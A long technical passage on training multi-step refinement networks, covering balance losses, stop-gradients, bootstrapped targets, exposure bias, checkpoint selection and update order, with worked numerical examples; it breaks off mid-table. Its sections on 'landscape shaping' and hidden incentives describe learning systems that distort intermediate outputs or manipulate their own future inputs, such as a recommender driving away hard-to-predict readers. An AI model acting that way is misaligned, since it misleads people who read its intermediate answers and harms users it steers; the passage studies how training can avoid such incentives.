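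| Sampler | Average squared log residual | C | Symmetric KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P_F(A) = 0.2, Z = 5 | 0.38 | 2.5 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| P_F(A) = 0.01, Z = 4 | 0.21 | 50 | 2.25 | 3.19 |

The second sampler has a lower loss but is much further from the target, because its training data almost never include A.

The bound also gives one reason to be careful with local losses. For trajectory balance, c is at most 2. For detailed balance, it can grow with the number of steps, since small errors on many steps can add up to a large error at the end. With P_F(A) = 0.2, the bound is 0.83 for detailed balance and 0.59 for trajectory balance. A small local loss therefore guarantees less, though this doesn't prove that detailed balance gives worse samplers.

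Hu and colleagues also proved that the average loss over T updates falls in proportion to 1/T, down to a level that depends on what the network can represent. The rate is the same for detailed balance and trajectory balance, so the theory doesn't favour either in the long run. The proof assumes that training samples cover all the relevant places and don't change too abruptly, and that the gradient responds well enough to errors. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions still need checking in practice, particularly for neural networks.

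### How much room is left for shaping

In the bowl example, a loss on the final answer was zero for many distorted landscapes. Balance losses allow much less distortion because they compare probabilities with a fixed reward for every possible object. Detailed balance, trajectory balance and subtrajectory balance are all minimised by the same perfect sampler, apart from the choice between construction orders. A sampler that steered its later steps towards a favoured object would produce it too often, and the loss would rise if training sampled the affected trajectories.

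The losses differ in the errors that remain when training stops early. Under detailed balance, an early choice can perfectly match a wrong flow estimate, as P_F(A) = 1/5 does in the worked example. An auditor who checked only that step's loss would find nothing wrong, but checking every step would reveal the error after A. Under trajectory balance, the error affects the loss for the whole path, but the loss doesn't show which step is responsible.

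Limited capacity can cause a subtler kind of adaptation, in which an early choice adjusts to a weakness in a later one even though no gradient passes between the states. Suppose the network can't distinguish x1 from x2 and always chooses between them with equal probability. F(A) can no longer fit both rewards, so under detailed balance it settles at 3.46, a compromise between the 2 that would suit x1 and the 6 that would suit x2. The network then chooses A with probability 0.46 instead of 0.5. Trajectory balance gives the same result. A fixed target of 4 for F(A) would prevent this, but computing that target requires adding up all the rewards that the network can reach from A, which is rarely practical outside toy examples.

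## Targets that the network makes for itself

Detailed balance avoids that sum by using a bootstrapped target, meaning one built from the network's own estimate of the flow through the next state. The target is still local, and a stop-gradient can block gradients through it. But the network learned that estimate from later steps, so the target can carry information about them back to earlier ones.

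### How values travel backwards

Temporal-difference learning is the simplest example. It comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect reward over a sequence of steps. The network estimates the value V(s) of each state, meaning the total reward still to come, and compares it with the next reward r plus its own estimate for the next state s′:

loss = (V(s) − sg(r + V(s′)))²

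With a learning rate of 1, each update replaces V(s) with r + V(s′). Take a chain of three states in which the only reward is 1, paid on leaving the last state. All values start at 0, and each sweep updates the states in forward order:

| Sweep | V(s₁) | V(s₂) | V(s₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After three sweeps, the first state's value reflects a reward three steps away, although no gradient passed between states. *Dual RL* (2023) explains that the stop-gradient blocks the gradient through the target, but the target's value still changes at the next iteration because the parameters have changed. The method is called semi-gradient because it follows only part of the loss's gradient.

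Q-learning extends the idea to choices. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a, and its target is r plus the value of the best action in the next state. Suppose the first state also has an exit that gives an immediate reward of 0.5. For the first two sweeps, continuing has a value of 0, so the system chooses the exit. On the third sweep, the value of continuing rises to 1, and the system gives up the immediate reward for the later one. Q-learning therefore learns to pursue later rewards even with a stop-gradient on every target. Designers can limit this by discounting later rewards. If each further step halves their value, continuing is worth only 0.25 and the system takes the exit.

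The stop-gradient does prevent a different problem. Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, and that B then gives a reward of 1 and C a reward of 0. The correct values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A single number at A can't match both outcomes, so without a stop-gradient, training can reduce the error at A by moving the values of B and C closer together. Minimizing the total squared error gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C, while training with the stop-gradient gives the correct values of 1 and 0.

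Without a stop-gradient on the target, training makes later estimates less accurate so that an earlier prediction looks better, which is very similar to landscape shaping. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) shows that methods that follow the full gradient have a bias of this kind, which grows with the randomness of the environment. Full gradients can also lead to false minima in a deterministic problem, as *Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2008) found for a related loss.

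### GFlowNets as reinforcement learning

In detailed balance, F(s) plays the part of a learned value. Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, made this exact for GFlowNets with a fixed backward policy. They define a reinforcement learning problem in which each construction step earns log P_B(s|s′) and each finished object earns log R(x). The system also earns a bonus equal to the entropy of each choice, a measure of how random the choice is. The best policy for this problem is the GFlowNet's forward policy, and the best values are

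V(s) = log F(s) and Q(s, s′) = log F(s → s′)

where F(s → s′) is the flow along one step. Instead of taking the maximum over actions, the value of a state adds up their exponentials:

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, s′)

In the earlier three-outcome example, V(A) is log 4 and the value of the start is log 8.

Tiapkin and colleagues also proved that the total return of any policy is log Z minus the KL divergence between its trajectories and the correct ones. The best return in the example is log 8, or 2.08, and only the correct sampler achieves it. A policy that always builds the object with the highest reward gets log 4, or 1.39, because it earns no entropy bonus. Looking ahead to maximize return therefore leads to the intended sampler, not to a search for the single best object.

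The backward policy matters when an object can be built in several orders. Suppose again that both A and B can also lead to x4, with reward 2. Without the log P_B terms, each of the two paths would count the full reward, and the sampler would produce x4 a third of the time instead of a fifth. In *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2024) showed that the correction only needs to have the right total along each trajectory.

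They also extended the equivalence to segments of any length. With this corrected reward, the subtrajectory balance loss equals the loss of Path Consistency Learning, an existing reinforcement learning method, up to a constant factor. For single steps, detailed balance corresponds to soft Q-learning, which is Q-learning with an entropy bonus. The matched methods performed similarly in three sets of experiments, as the theory predicts.

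One of these tasks was to build evolutionary trees that require few mutations. Deleu and colleagues measured how well the log-probability of each tree correlated with its score. Detailed balance did better than trajectory balance on four of six datasets (0.86 against 0.58 on one of them) and was nearly equal on the other two. This version of detailed balance used scores for partly built trees, so the result fits Pan and colleagues' earlier finding that local losses do well when part of each target is known. On small graphs of random variables, trajectory balance did better.

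The equivalence has limits. The theory of Tiapkin and colleagues doesn't cover a learned backward policy, and Deleu and colleagues assume that each construction action has a known, deterministic result.

### Which side of the balance to detach

In the detailed balance condition, F(s) is on the source side and F(s′) on the target side, and the ordinary loss sends a gradient to both. Using a frozen copy of the network to compute F(s′) acts as a stop-gradient on the target side. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the loss then becomes a form of soft Q-learning.

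The choice of side determines the direction in which information travels. Return to the example where the network wrongly estimates F(A) as 1, with Z = 5 and P_F(A) = 1/5, and suppose it trains on its own samples:

| Stop-gradient on | What happens to F(A) | Final P_F(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Target side | The steps after A raise it to 4 | 1/2 |
| Neither side | The steps after A raise it while the step into A pulls it down | 1/2, more slowly |
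| Source side | It stays at 1, which matches the step into A | 1/5 |

With the source side detached, the steps after A can't change F(A). They can only change the choice between x1 and x2, which is already correct. F(A) then learns only from the step into A, where the error is zero, so on average nothing changes and the sampler stays wrong. A stop-gradient on the wrong side removes the influence of later steps, but it also removes the learning signal, because the reward can't reach earlier choices.

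### Does landscape shaping return?

If bootstrapped targets make early steps far-sighted, a stop-gradient may not achieve its purpose. The argument runs as follows:

1. A bootstrapped target for one step contains the network's estimate for the next step.
2. Training on still later steps, and ultimately on the final result, produced that estimate.
3. Training therefore favours an early output according to what later steps are likely to do with it.
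4. Whole-trajectory training also favours early outputs for their effect on later steps, and it can cause landscape shaping.
5. So landscape shaping can return even if no gradient passes between steps.

The three-state chain supports the first three premises, but the inference from the last premise to the conclusion is weak. Whole-trajectory training distorted the bowl because many false landscapes had zero loss, not simply because it took later steps into account. A bootstrapped loss with a suitable anchor can have a single zero-loss solution, in which case any false estimate causes an error somewhere.

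In the GFlowNet example, F(A) has to be 4 because the rewards reachable from A add up to 4. This value carries information about later steps, but only what the network needs to sample in proportion to the reward, which is the declared objective.

The reward alone doesn't fully specify the flow, as *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) notes, so the anchor has to include a fixed reward and a fixed backward policy. Training must also cover all the relevant steps, and the network must be able to represent the solution.

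Under these conditions, the reply is convincing about false estimates. However, Q-learning doesn't make the steps short-sighted. Suppose the first step can output either an intermediate answer that scores 0.5 but doesn't help later steps, or one that scores 0 but leads them to a final score of 1. A loss on the intermediate answer alone favours the more accurate answer, while Q-learning favours the one that leads to the better final score.

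Q-learning has succeeded if the declared objective is the final score, but it has failed if people will read the intermediate answer as the system's actual estimate. Bootstrapping causes this failure without any gradient between steps. Each output that should be accurate in its own right needs its own target from outside the network.

### Targets without an anchor

Suppose two steps each learn to copy the other:

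loss = (V₁ − sg(V₂))² + (V₂ − sg(V₁))²

The loss is zero whenever V₁ and V₂ are equal. If V₁ starts at 0.2 and V₂ at 0.7, updating V₁ first with a learning rate of 1 leaves both at 0.7, and updating V₂ first leaves both at 0.2. Both results are arbitrary, and any other loss that is slightly lower at some shared value can move both steps there.

Even a weak anchor removes this freedom. Suppose V₂ also has to match a data value of 1, with a tenth of the weight it gives to matching V₁. The only solution is now V₁ = V₂ = 1, but if each update solves for one value exactly, every round removes only about 9% of the remaining error. A larger weight on the data value would make training converge faster to the same solution.

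A refinement system can have the same problem if one large step is trained to end where two of the network's own small steps end, as in some methods for speeding up diffusion models. In the bowl with a = 1, two small steps cover 19% of the distance to the lowest point b, and one large step can do the same wherever b is. If both kinds of step share b, this loss determines what fraction of the distance the large step covers but does not constrain b.

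When the network outputs lists of features instead of single numbers, the same freedom allows collapse. Some image models are trained to give similar features to two versions of a picture, and a network can do this perfectly by giving every picture the same features. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) examines this in a small linear model. With a stop-gradient on one side and an extra layer called a projection head, the distance between the features for two labels quickly levelled off above zero. Only one side receives a gradient, so the two sides no longer pull each other together. The stop-gradient helps here by changing the path that training takes, but it doesn't give the features a correct value, as an anchor would.

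### Consistency models

Consistency models apply bootstrapping to image generation. Instead of removing noise over many steps, a consistency model learns to jump from any noise level straight to the clean image. Song, Dhariwal and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Models*, train this by adding the same noise pattern z to an image x at two neighbouring strengths, σ and a slightly larger σ′, and requiring the predictions to agree:

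loss = distance between f(x + σ′z, σ′) and sg(f(x + σz, σ))

The target is the network's prediction from the less noisy image, so information travels from clean images towards noisy ones, much as it travels backwards along the three-state chain. At the lowest noise level, the architecture forces the network to return its input unchanged. Without this boundary condition, a network that always outputs zero would have zero loss.

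In a variant called consistency distillation, Song and colleagues use a trained diffusion model to calculate the less noisy image of each pair. They proved that if the distillation loss is exactly zero and the network is smooth enough, the network's error shrinks towards zero as the noise levels get closer together. But this error is relative to the path that the diffusion model defines, so any mistakes in that model remain.

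On CIFAR-10, distillation reached an FID of 3.55 in one step, compared with 8.70 for training from data alone. Song and Dhariwal (2023), in *Improved Techniques for Training Consistency Models*, closed this gap with several changes to training from data alone, which lowered its FID to 2.83, and to 2.51 with a deeper network. *Stable Continuous-Time Consistency Distillation* (2026) again found that distilled models performed much better than one trained without a teacher, on small ImageNet images and in the limit of infinitely close noise levels. So a teacher isn't always necessary, but a fixed source of targets still seems to make training much easier.

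### Slow target networks

Bootstrapped targets move whenever the network changes, which can make training unstable. A common remedy is a target network, a second copy of the parameters that changes slowly:

θ⁻ ← μθ⁻ + (1 − μ)θ

Here θ is the current network, θ⁻ is the copy that computes the targets, and μ sets how slowly the copy follows θ. *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017) used μ = 0.99 early in training and 0.999 later. The network improves quickly at first, so its old parameters are soon out of date. Later, it helps to average over more of the past parameters.

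A target network delays the influence of later steps but doesn't remove it. In the three-state chain, if the target network copies the current values only after every 100 sweeps, the first state reaches a value of 1 on sweep 201 instead of sweep 3.

The delay can also weaken the influence of the data on training. Song and colleagues had found that a slow copy made consistency training more stable and improved the results, but Song and Dhariwal used a simple example to show a flaw. In their example, every training image is the same number ξ, and the network has one parameter θ, which should equal ξ. If the two noise levels are 2 times and 2.2 times the minimum, the loss is lowest when θ is a weighted average of ξ (8%) and the copy's old value θ⁻ (92%). With levels of 2 and 2.02 times the minimum, the weight on ξ falls to 1%. As the gap between the levels approaches zero, the loss depends only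 on the difference between θ and θ⁻, and not on the data.

At any finite spacing, repeated updates would still lead to ξ, though slowly. Song and Dhariwal removed the averaging so that the target always uses the current parameters (still with a stop-gradient), and image quality improved markedly. They still recommend close spacing late in training because it makes the targets more accurate, and they increase the number of intervals from 10 to 1,280.

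### Divergence

Some bootstrapped training never converges. Suppose a network has a single parameter w and estimates the values of two successive states as w and 2w. There are no rewards, so w should be 0. Each update at the first state moves w towards the target 2w, which grows as w does. With a learning rate of 0.1, w rises from 1 to about 117 after 50 of these updates.

Updates at the second state have the opposite effect, because its target is the real reward of 0. Each one reduces w by 40%, while an update at the first state raises it by 10%. On average, w shrinks if more than a fifth of the updates are at the second state. A run that passes through both states easily meets this condition, but training on selected states may not. So an anchor helps only if training visits it often enough, especially when states share parameters.

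According to *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020), semi-gradient methods converge less robustly than true gradient descent but are reliable in important cases, including linear estimates. The convergence guarantee for linear estimates depends on training on states about as often as real runs visit them. Deep networks have no such general guarantee. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the moving targets leave the loss without a proper gradient field, so the usual analysis of gradient descent doesn't apply. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that semi-gradient methods still generally work well in practice.

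Consistency models can also diverge. In the version with infinitely close noise levels, Song and Dhariwal saw training fail when the network was too sensitive to tiny differences in noise level. A less sensitive encoding of the noise level fixed this.

### Recent refinement models

Several refinement systems from 2025 and 2026 combine bootstrapped targets with anchors. *Temporal Difference Learning for Diffusion Models* (Ying, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a temporal-difference loss to ordinary denoising. The loss compares how much the network's prediction changes between two noise levels with how much it should change, as calculated from the clean image.

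If e(t) is the prediction error at noise level t, and e⁻(t−k) is the error of a slowly updated copy at a less noisy level, the loss is

‖e(t) − e⁻(t−k)‖²

The loss is zero when the two errors are equal, even if neither is zero. Used alone on a single pair of levels, it would train the noisier step to reproduce the other step's error. Ying and colleagues prevent this by giving the least noisy levels exact targets from the data and by including the ordinary denoising loss in every update. With unlimited capacity, the combined loss has the same best solution as denoising alone, so any benefit must come from how training reaches that solution or how a network with limited capacity approximates it. The method improved image quality, with the largest gains when generation used few steps.

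*Consistency Deep Equilibrium Models* (Lin, Ling and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination to speed up networks that refine a hidden state until it stops changing. The method first runs a trained network and stores its states. A second network then learns to predict the final state directly from any earlier one. One loss makes its predictions from neighbouring states agree, and another compares each prediction with the stored final state. With the same small number of steps, the new network was 2 to 20 times as accurate as the original type. The stored final states give the hidden states a fixed target, which ordinary data can't provide, but the second network also learns to reproduce whatever the original computed, including any landscape shaping.

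Data can also supply only a small share of the targets. *Temporal Difference Flows* (2025) describes diffusion models that predict which states a system will visit in future. With probability γ, the target is a sample from the model's previous version, and otherwise it is an observed state. At γ = 0.95, only one target in twenty comes directly from data. This can still be enough, because each round of training carries information from the observed states into predictions further ahead.

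Language models can generate their own targets too. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026), a model rewrites its reasoning to remove detours and then trains on the shorter version. A program accepts a rewrite only if it passes a check against a verified solution, which the model never sees while rewriting. If no rewrite in a batch passes, training skips this loss for that batch.

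The verified solution anchors the targets because the model can't change it, but it mainly constrains the answer. A rewrite that reaches the right answer through a faulty intermediate step could still pass, and the model would then learn that step as a target.

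## Influence that passes outside the gradient

Steps can depend on each other even when every target comes from data or a fixed rule and a stop-gradient separates every pair of steps. An early step determines which states later steps receive. Developers may keep whichever version of the network gives the best final answers. The steps also usually share weights, which can change partway through a run. Such dependence is landscape shaping only if training favours an early step because of what it does to later ones.

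### Training on the network's own states

A denoising step is trained on correct answers with noise added, but at inference its input is the previous step's output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A small early error can produce a candidate unlike any in training, and the next step may then make a larger error.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied the problem in networks that copy an expert, for example by steering a car in a racing game. If the network errs with probability ε on states that the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps of its own. With ε = 1% and T = 20, that is 4 mistakes instead of 0.2. Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

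1. Train the network on the expert's runs.
2. Let the network run, and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action at each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain and repeat.

The extra cost is then roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on the collected states and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T rather than T².

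The "expert" in a refinement system would be a rule that gives the correct step from any state. The bowl has such a rule, since the slope at y should always be y − 1. DAgger also treats the visited states as fixed data during each round of training, so no step gets credit for leading to states where later errors are small. The stop-gradient on the sampling distribution had the same effect in GFlowNets.

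### When the target belongs to a different state

Scheduled sampling, a method for training networks that generate sequences, replaces some of the real earlier symbols with the network's own outputs but keeps the real next symbol as the target. *Professor Forcing* (2016) describes it as closely related to DAgger. An important difference is that DAgger gets its targets from an expert, which most datasets lack.

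Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, proved that scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum. Suppose the data contain only the sequences AA and BB, equally often, so the correct prediction after A is always A. Scheduled sampling can replace the first symbol with the network's own sample while keeping the original second symbol as the target. The sample is independent of the original sequence, so the target after a sampled A is B half the time, although an expert would still answer A. A network that sees its own symbol in half the examples learns to predict A after A with a probability of only 75%. If it always sees its own symbol, the probability falls to 50%, and the second symbol no longer depends on the first.

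Scheduled sampling makes later steps robust to earlier mistakes, but only by teaching them to ignore what came before. Huszár suggests that it still did well in an image-captioning contest because training stopped before reaching the optimum.

The problem disappears when the input has a single right answer. A Sudoku's solution, for example, remains a valid target at any state the network reaches. When there are several right answers, the target has to be chosen to fit the current state. *Energy-Based Reasoners* tested this on a chessboard puzzle with several valid ways to place the missing queens. Matching each run to the valid solution that best fit its current prediction raised accuracy from 72% to 100%.

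Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOAR*, apply training on self-generated states to image generators. Their method adds noise to a real image, takes one step with the current network under a stop-gradient, and mixes some of the original noise back in. It then trains the network to point from the resulting state to the original image. If z′ is that state, z₀ the clean image and σ the noise level, the target direction is

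(z′ − z₀)/σ

This comes from the data and requires no later steps. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same 286,119 images, it raised a score for following instructions about objects and layout from 0.70 to 0.78 and a score for legible text from 0.64 to 0.67.

But z₀ may no longer be the right target after the network's step. In the example with equally likely answers −1 and 1, a noisy answer of 0.5 at σ = 1 has a best estimate of 0.46. The table shows what happens after one step towards that estimate, without mixing noise back in:

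| Noise level after the step | New state | Correct estimate there | Average of the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.498 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.481 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

The original answers still average 0.46 because the step added no information about them. After a small step, 0.46 is close to the correct estimate. After a large step, using it as the target would teach the network to predict 0.46 when the correct estimate is close to 1. Qin and colleagues take only one small step because another clean image might suit the new state better. Replacing the original noise with fresh noise, which moves the state further from its image, lowered the two scores to 0.76 and 0.64. Qin and colleagues haven't yet measured whether the method reduces the variety of images.

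Video generators have the same difficulty over longer runs. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that a denoising loss on generated frames would need the correct continuation of those frames, which no dataset contains. *AR Forcing* (2026), which predicts what a robot will see, trains on generated histories but keeps the standard loss. This approach should work only while the generated history stays close to the recorded one.

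The Self Forcing method compares the distribution of whole generated videos with that of a trained model. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a video simulator for self-driving cars, uses this method with two denoising steps per frame and a stop-gradient on the stored features of earlier frames. The stop-gradient blocks only the path through those features. An early frame's training signal can still depend on later frames because the loss scores the whole video.

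When each state has its own correct target, training on self-generated states therefore makes later steps depend on earlier ones by accident. Early steps determine which states later steps are trained on, and with limited capacity this affects which errors remain, but training doesn't reward any step for making the next one's task easier. Wrong targets add a bias, but it doesn't favour steering.

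Training the steps to denoise correct answers with added noise closes this route entirely, because the designers fix the training states in advance. Another option is forward training, an earlier method that Ross and colleagues describe. It trains a separate network for each step in order, on the states that the finished earlier networks produce. Later steps can therefore adapt to earlier ones, but not the reverse. Training a separate network for each step is impractical when there are hundreds of steps.

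Even a small exception to the stop-gradient changes this assessment. *Form Follows Function* (Hakimi, 2026) trains a recursive puzzle solver with a loss on the last step only, after a series of detached warm-up steps. The solver completed 97.5% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. But about 1% of updates on Sudoku let the gradient reach back into the previous step to stabilize training. These updates reward one step for helping the next, although the experiments don't test how much they matter.

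### Selection by final accuracy

DAgger ends by choosing the network that performs best on validation runs. This selection needs no gradient, but it can still reward what a stop-gradient is meant to prevent training from rewarding.

Suppose a developer trains three versions of the bowl with slope targets, all with a = 1, and random variation leaves their lowest points at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. After ten steps from 0, they reach 0.59, 0.65 and 0.72. The right answer is 1, so comparing final answers would lead the developer to keep the third version, while comparing slopes would lead them to keep the second.

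If this happens repeatedly during training, the distortion can accumulate. Suppose each selection raises b by 0.1 and the slope targets then remove half of its distance from 1. Eventually b alternates between 1.1 and 1.2. If there is enough slope training between selections to remove 90% of the distance, b alternates between 1.01 and 1.11. With no slope training between selections, b would rise to about 1.54, the value that whole-trajectory training reaches for ten steps.

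In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated a similar effect in learning systems that influence their own future inputs. They call this change in inputs auto-induced distributional shift. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. An incentive to do the second may be present but "hidden", meaning that the learning algorithm doesn't respond to it.

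Two small tests check whether an incentive stays hidden. In one, a system predicts two random numbers, and the best prediction for both is 0. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, its average squared error on that number rises by at least 0.25, but the first number will have no randomness in the next round, which removes the error on it.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the system plays against its own previous action:

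| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward in the current round, but a system that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Training counts only the current reward, so the system should learn to defect. If it cooperates instead, it has responded to the hidden incentive.

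Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each copy's training loss stayed the same, but large populations with short intervals between selections often failed. A larger population is more likely to include an unusually far-sighted copy, and frequent selection lets that copy spread before ordinary training can correct it.

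When an outer learner that maximized total reward over several rounds replaced population-based training, the system learned to cooperate. It did not learn to cooperate when the total covered only one round. The pressure to cooperate is directed, because a total over several rounds includes the later effects of an action.

Population-based training, however, failed even when it selected after every round. A copy that cooperates now has usually cooperated before, so it tends to have a higher current reward than a habitual defector. Selection favours cooperation because of this correlation. Q-learning with no weight on future rewards could make the same mistake without any selection. It mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, though only after Krueger and colleagues gave it a particular starting state and one artificial memory.

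The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so another learner benefits from its cooperation. This brought failures close to the level of ordinary training, except that cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every round. Q-learning no longer failed at all.

Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Population-based training improved accuracy faster but also changed the readers faster. Among systems of equal accuracy, it changed readers more only above 60% accuracy, so weak systems didn't exploit the incentive. Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverged and required different predictions.

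In a refinement system, the later steps act as the environment. Selecting networks by their final answers creates directed pressure, because an early step can raise the score through its effect on later steps. Context swapping would not remove this pressure in the bowl example, because a higher b would still bring the final answer closer to 1 even if a network performed only one step of another network's run. Swapping can help if each step has its own score, because a network then can't lower its own later losses by producing easy states.

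A single selection applies little pressure. Choosing one of 1,000 checkpoints (saved versions of the network) provides at most about 10 bits of information, whereas a gradient adjusts every parameter on every update. Selection can therefore favour distortions that already exist by chance, but it can't build a complicated one unless it is repeated many times during training.

Selection can also happen during training. *Energy-Based Reasoners* runs two attempts at each puzzle and trains only on the one with the lower loss at the end of a segment, which raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 98.96% to 99.36%. This concentrates training on states from attempts that were going well, though it doesn't directly reinforce the steps that led to the better endpoint.

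Choosing the number of steps by final accuracy can hide a distortion in the landscape, though it can't cause one. The bowl with its lowest point at 3.69 gives the right answer after exactly three steps, so a developer who tried every number from one to ten would pick three and find no error.

Developers can close this route by choosing checkpoints and settings based on their local losses on a fixed set of states, and by setting the number of steps in advance. They can also pick a network at random from the training sequence. Ross and colleagues note that DAgger's guarantee still holds for a network picked this way. The Scientist AI proposal bans selecting checkpoints by the consequences of their answers. With these restrictions, developers must sometimes discard a network that gives better answers.

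### Shared weights and the order of updates

The remaining route is through the training updates themselves. Meta-learning, which trains networks to learn new tasks quickly, illustrates this. MAML trains starting weights to perform well after a few gradient updates on a new task. It backpropagates through those updates, which requires second derivatives. First-order MAML avoids these by putting a stop-gradient on the updates. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile, an even simpler method that trains on one task for several updates, then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the resulting weights.

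Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients of two losses at the starting weights, H₁ and H₂ their matrices of second derivatives, and α the learning rate. The first update changes the weights, so the second gradient is now approximately g₂ − αH₂g₁. The total is

g₁ + g₂ − αH₂g₁

If either loss is equally likely to come first, the average of the last term is

−(α/2) ∇(g₁ · g₂)

Gradient descent moves against the total, so this term pushes the weights towards places where g₁ · g₂ is larger. There, an update on one loss helps the other more, or harms it less. The effect comes from taking the second gradient after the first update, without computing a second derivative.

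This effect appears even with a single weight θ and two losses, (θ − 1)²/2 and 3(θ + 1)²/2, whose sum is smallest at θ = −0.5. When training takes one gradient step on each loss in random order, with step size α = 0.1, the average update is zero at about θ = −0.54, where the two gradients conflict slightly less.

Nichol and colleagues calculated how strong this term is after k updates, relative to the ordinary gradient. They also compared the three methods on recognizing new types of object from five pictures of each:

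| Method | Relative strength of the agreement term | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MAML | 2(k − 1)α | 63.1% |
| First-order MAML | (k − 1)α | 63.2% |
| Reptile | (k − 1)α/2 | 66.0% |

The stop-gradient in first-order MAML removes half of the term but did not reduce accuracy here. So blocking the gradient through a sequence of weight updates doesn't prevent training from finding weights that adapt quickly.

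Recursive puzzle solvers have a similar training loop. *Less is More* trains on the same puzzles for up to 16 supervised rounds, detaching the state between rounds and updating the weights after each one. If each batch of puzzles counts as a task, this is Reptile with the starting weights moved all the way to the weights reached after the last round.

The analysis only partly carries over, because refinement steps have a fixed order. The extra term then has two parts:

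H₂g₁ = ½∇(g₁ · g₂) + ½(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

The second part averages to zero if the losses are applied in random order, but not if the order is fixed. In the example with one weight, θ ends each round at −0.62 if the second loss always comes last, and at −0.46 if the first does. Training is therefore also biased toward the most recently used loss.

The effect may also be small in practice. According to *Less is More*, the earlier solver HRM averaged fewer than two rounds per Sudoku during training because of early stopping, and the term vanishes when k = 1. The effect may differ between types of training. *Towards Omni-generalizable Neural Methods for Vehicle Routing Problems* (2023) found that Reptile approximated the second-order gradient poorly in a reinforcement learning problem.

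Ordinary training can still change how a network learns later. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) fine-tuned language models on definitions marked with one of two meaningless tags. One tag always marked definitions that were consistent with the rest of the training data, and the second marked inconsistent ones. When the models then trained on new definitions alone, they learned more from those with the reliable tag, and the gradients of those definitions were better aligned with those of related questions. The effect weakened with larger batches and practically disappeared when each update used all the data. However, overall performance also fell, so the experiment doesn't establish that the order of updates was the cause.

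None of this creates directed pressure towards steering. The agreement term favours weights for which learning at one step also helps at another, but the calculation treats the states as fixed data, so an early step gets no credit for the state it passes on. If the network can meet every local target exactly, both gradients are zero at the solution and the extra term disappears. In the bowl example, training with slope targets still gives b = 1. When the network can't meet every target, the order of updates can change the compromise between targets, which may accidentally correlate the steps' errors.

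This route also takes the fewest resources to close. The optimizer can sum the gradients from all the steps of a run and update the weights once. This needs little extra memory because each step's gradient is available before the next step begins. Alternatively, each batch can mix steps from unrelated puzzles, as denoising training mixes images and noise levels. Successive updates then still favour agreement between batches, but no longer between successive steps of the same run.

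## What the remedy costs in capability

These precautions also make refinement networks less accurate. Most of the evidence on how much accuracy is lost comes from HRM, TRM and later puzzle solvers, in which researchers have varied how far back the gradient reaches. All these solvers are still trained toward the right final answer, so the experiments measure the effect of truncating the gradient but not of the stricter remedy, which gives each step a local target from data. The closest evidence on the stricter remedy remains IRED, which beat IREM on most tasks, and the separately trained image classifiers, which came within two points of end-to-end training.

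### Cutting the gradient inside a segment

TRM's gradient covers only the last of the three seven-call rounds in each segment. In *Less is More*, TRM trained with this gradient on 1,000 puzzles and reshuffled copies of them, then solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles. It solved 56.5% when trained with a one-step gradient, which covers only the last update to the working state and the update to the answer. Both versions had the same number of parameters and made the same number of calls.

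That 31-point drop is the largest in the paper's ablation table, which changes one component at a time. It removes nearly all of TRM's advantage over HRM, which uses a one-step gradient and scored 55.0%.

Even the better TRM backpropagates through only a third of each segment, so the comparison doesn't show what backpropagating through all 21 calls would achieve. With four rounds of nine calls, TRM scored 84.2%, and rounds of 13 calls ran out of memory. *Less is More* also reports that sending the gradient through four of the last seven calls did not help, and that running the network to a fixed point, the condition under which theory supports a one-step gradient, made training slower and the results worse.

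Steps without a gradient can still be useful. HRM scored 46.4% with two calls per segment, both with a gradient, and 61.6% with twelve calls, only the last two with a gradient. Adding more calls barely helped. But a small TRM with three calls per segment, all with a gradient, scored 63.2%, better than the 21-call version with a one-step gradient.

Milder truncation has had mixed effects. *Random Recursive Models* tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples:

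| Steps per segment | Steps with a gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
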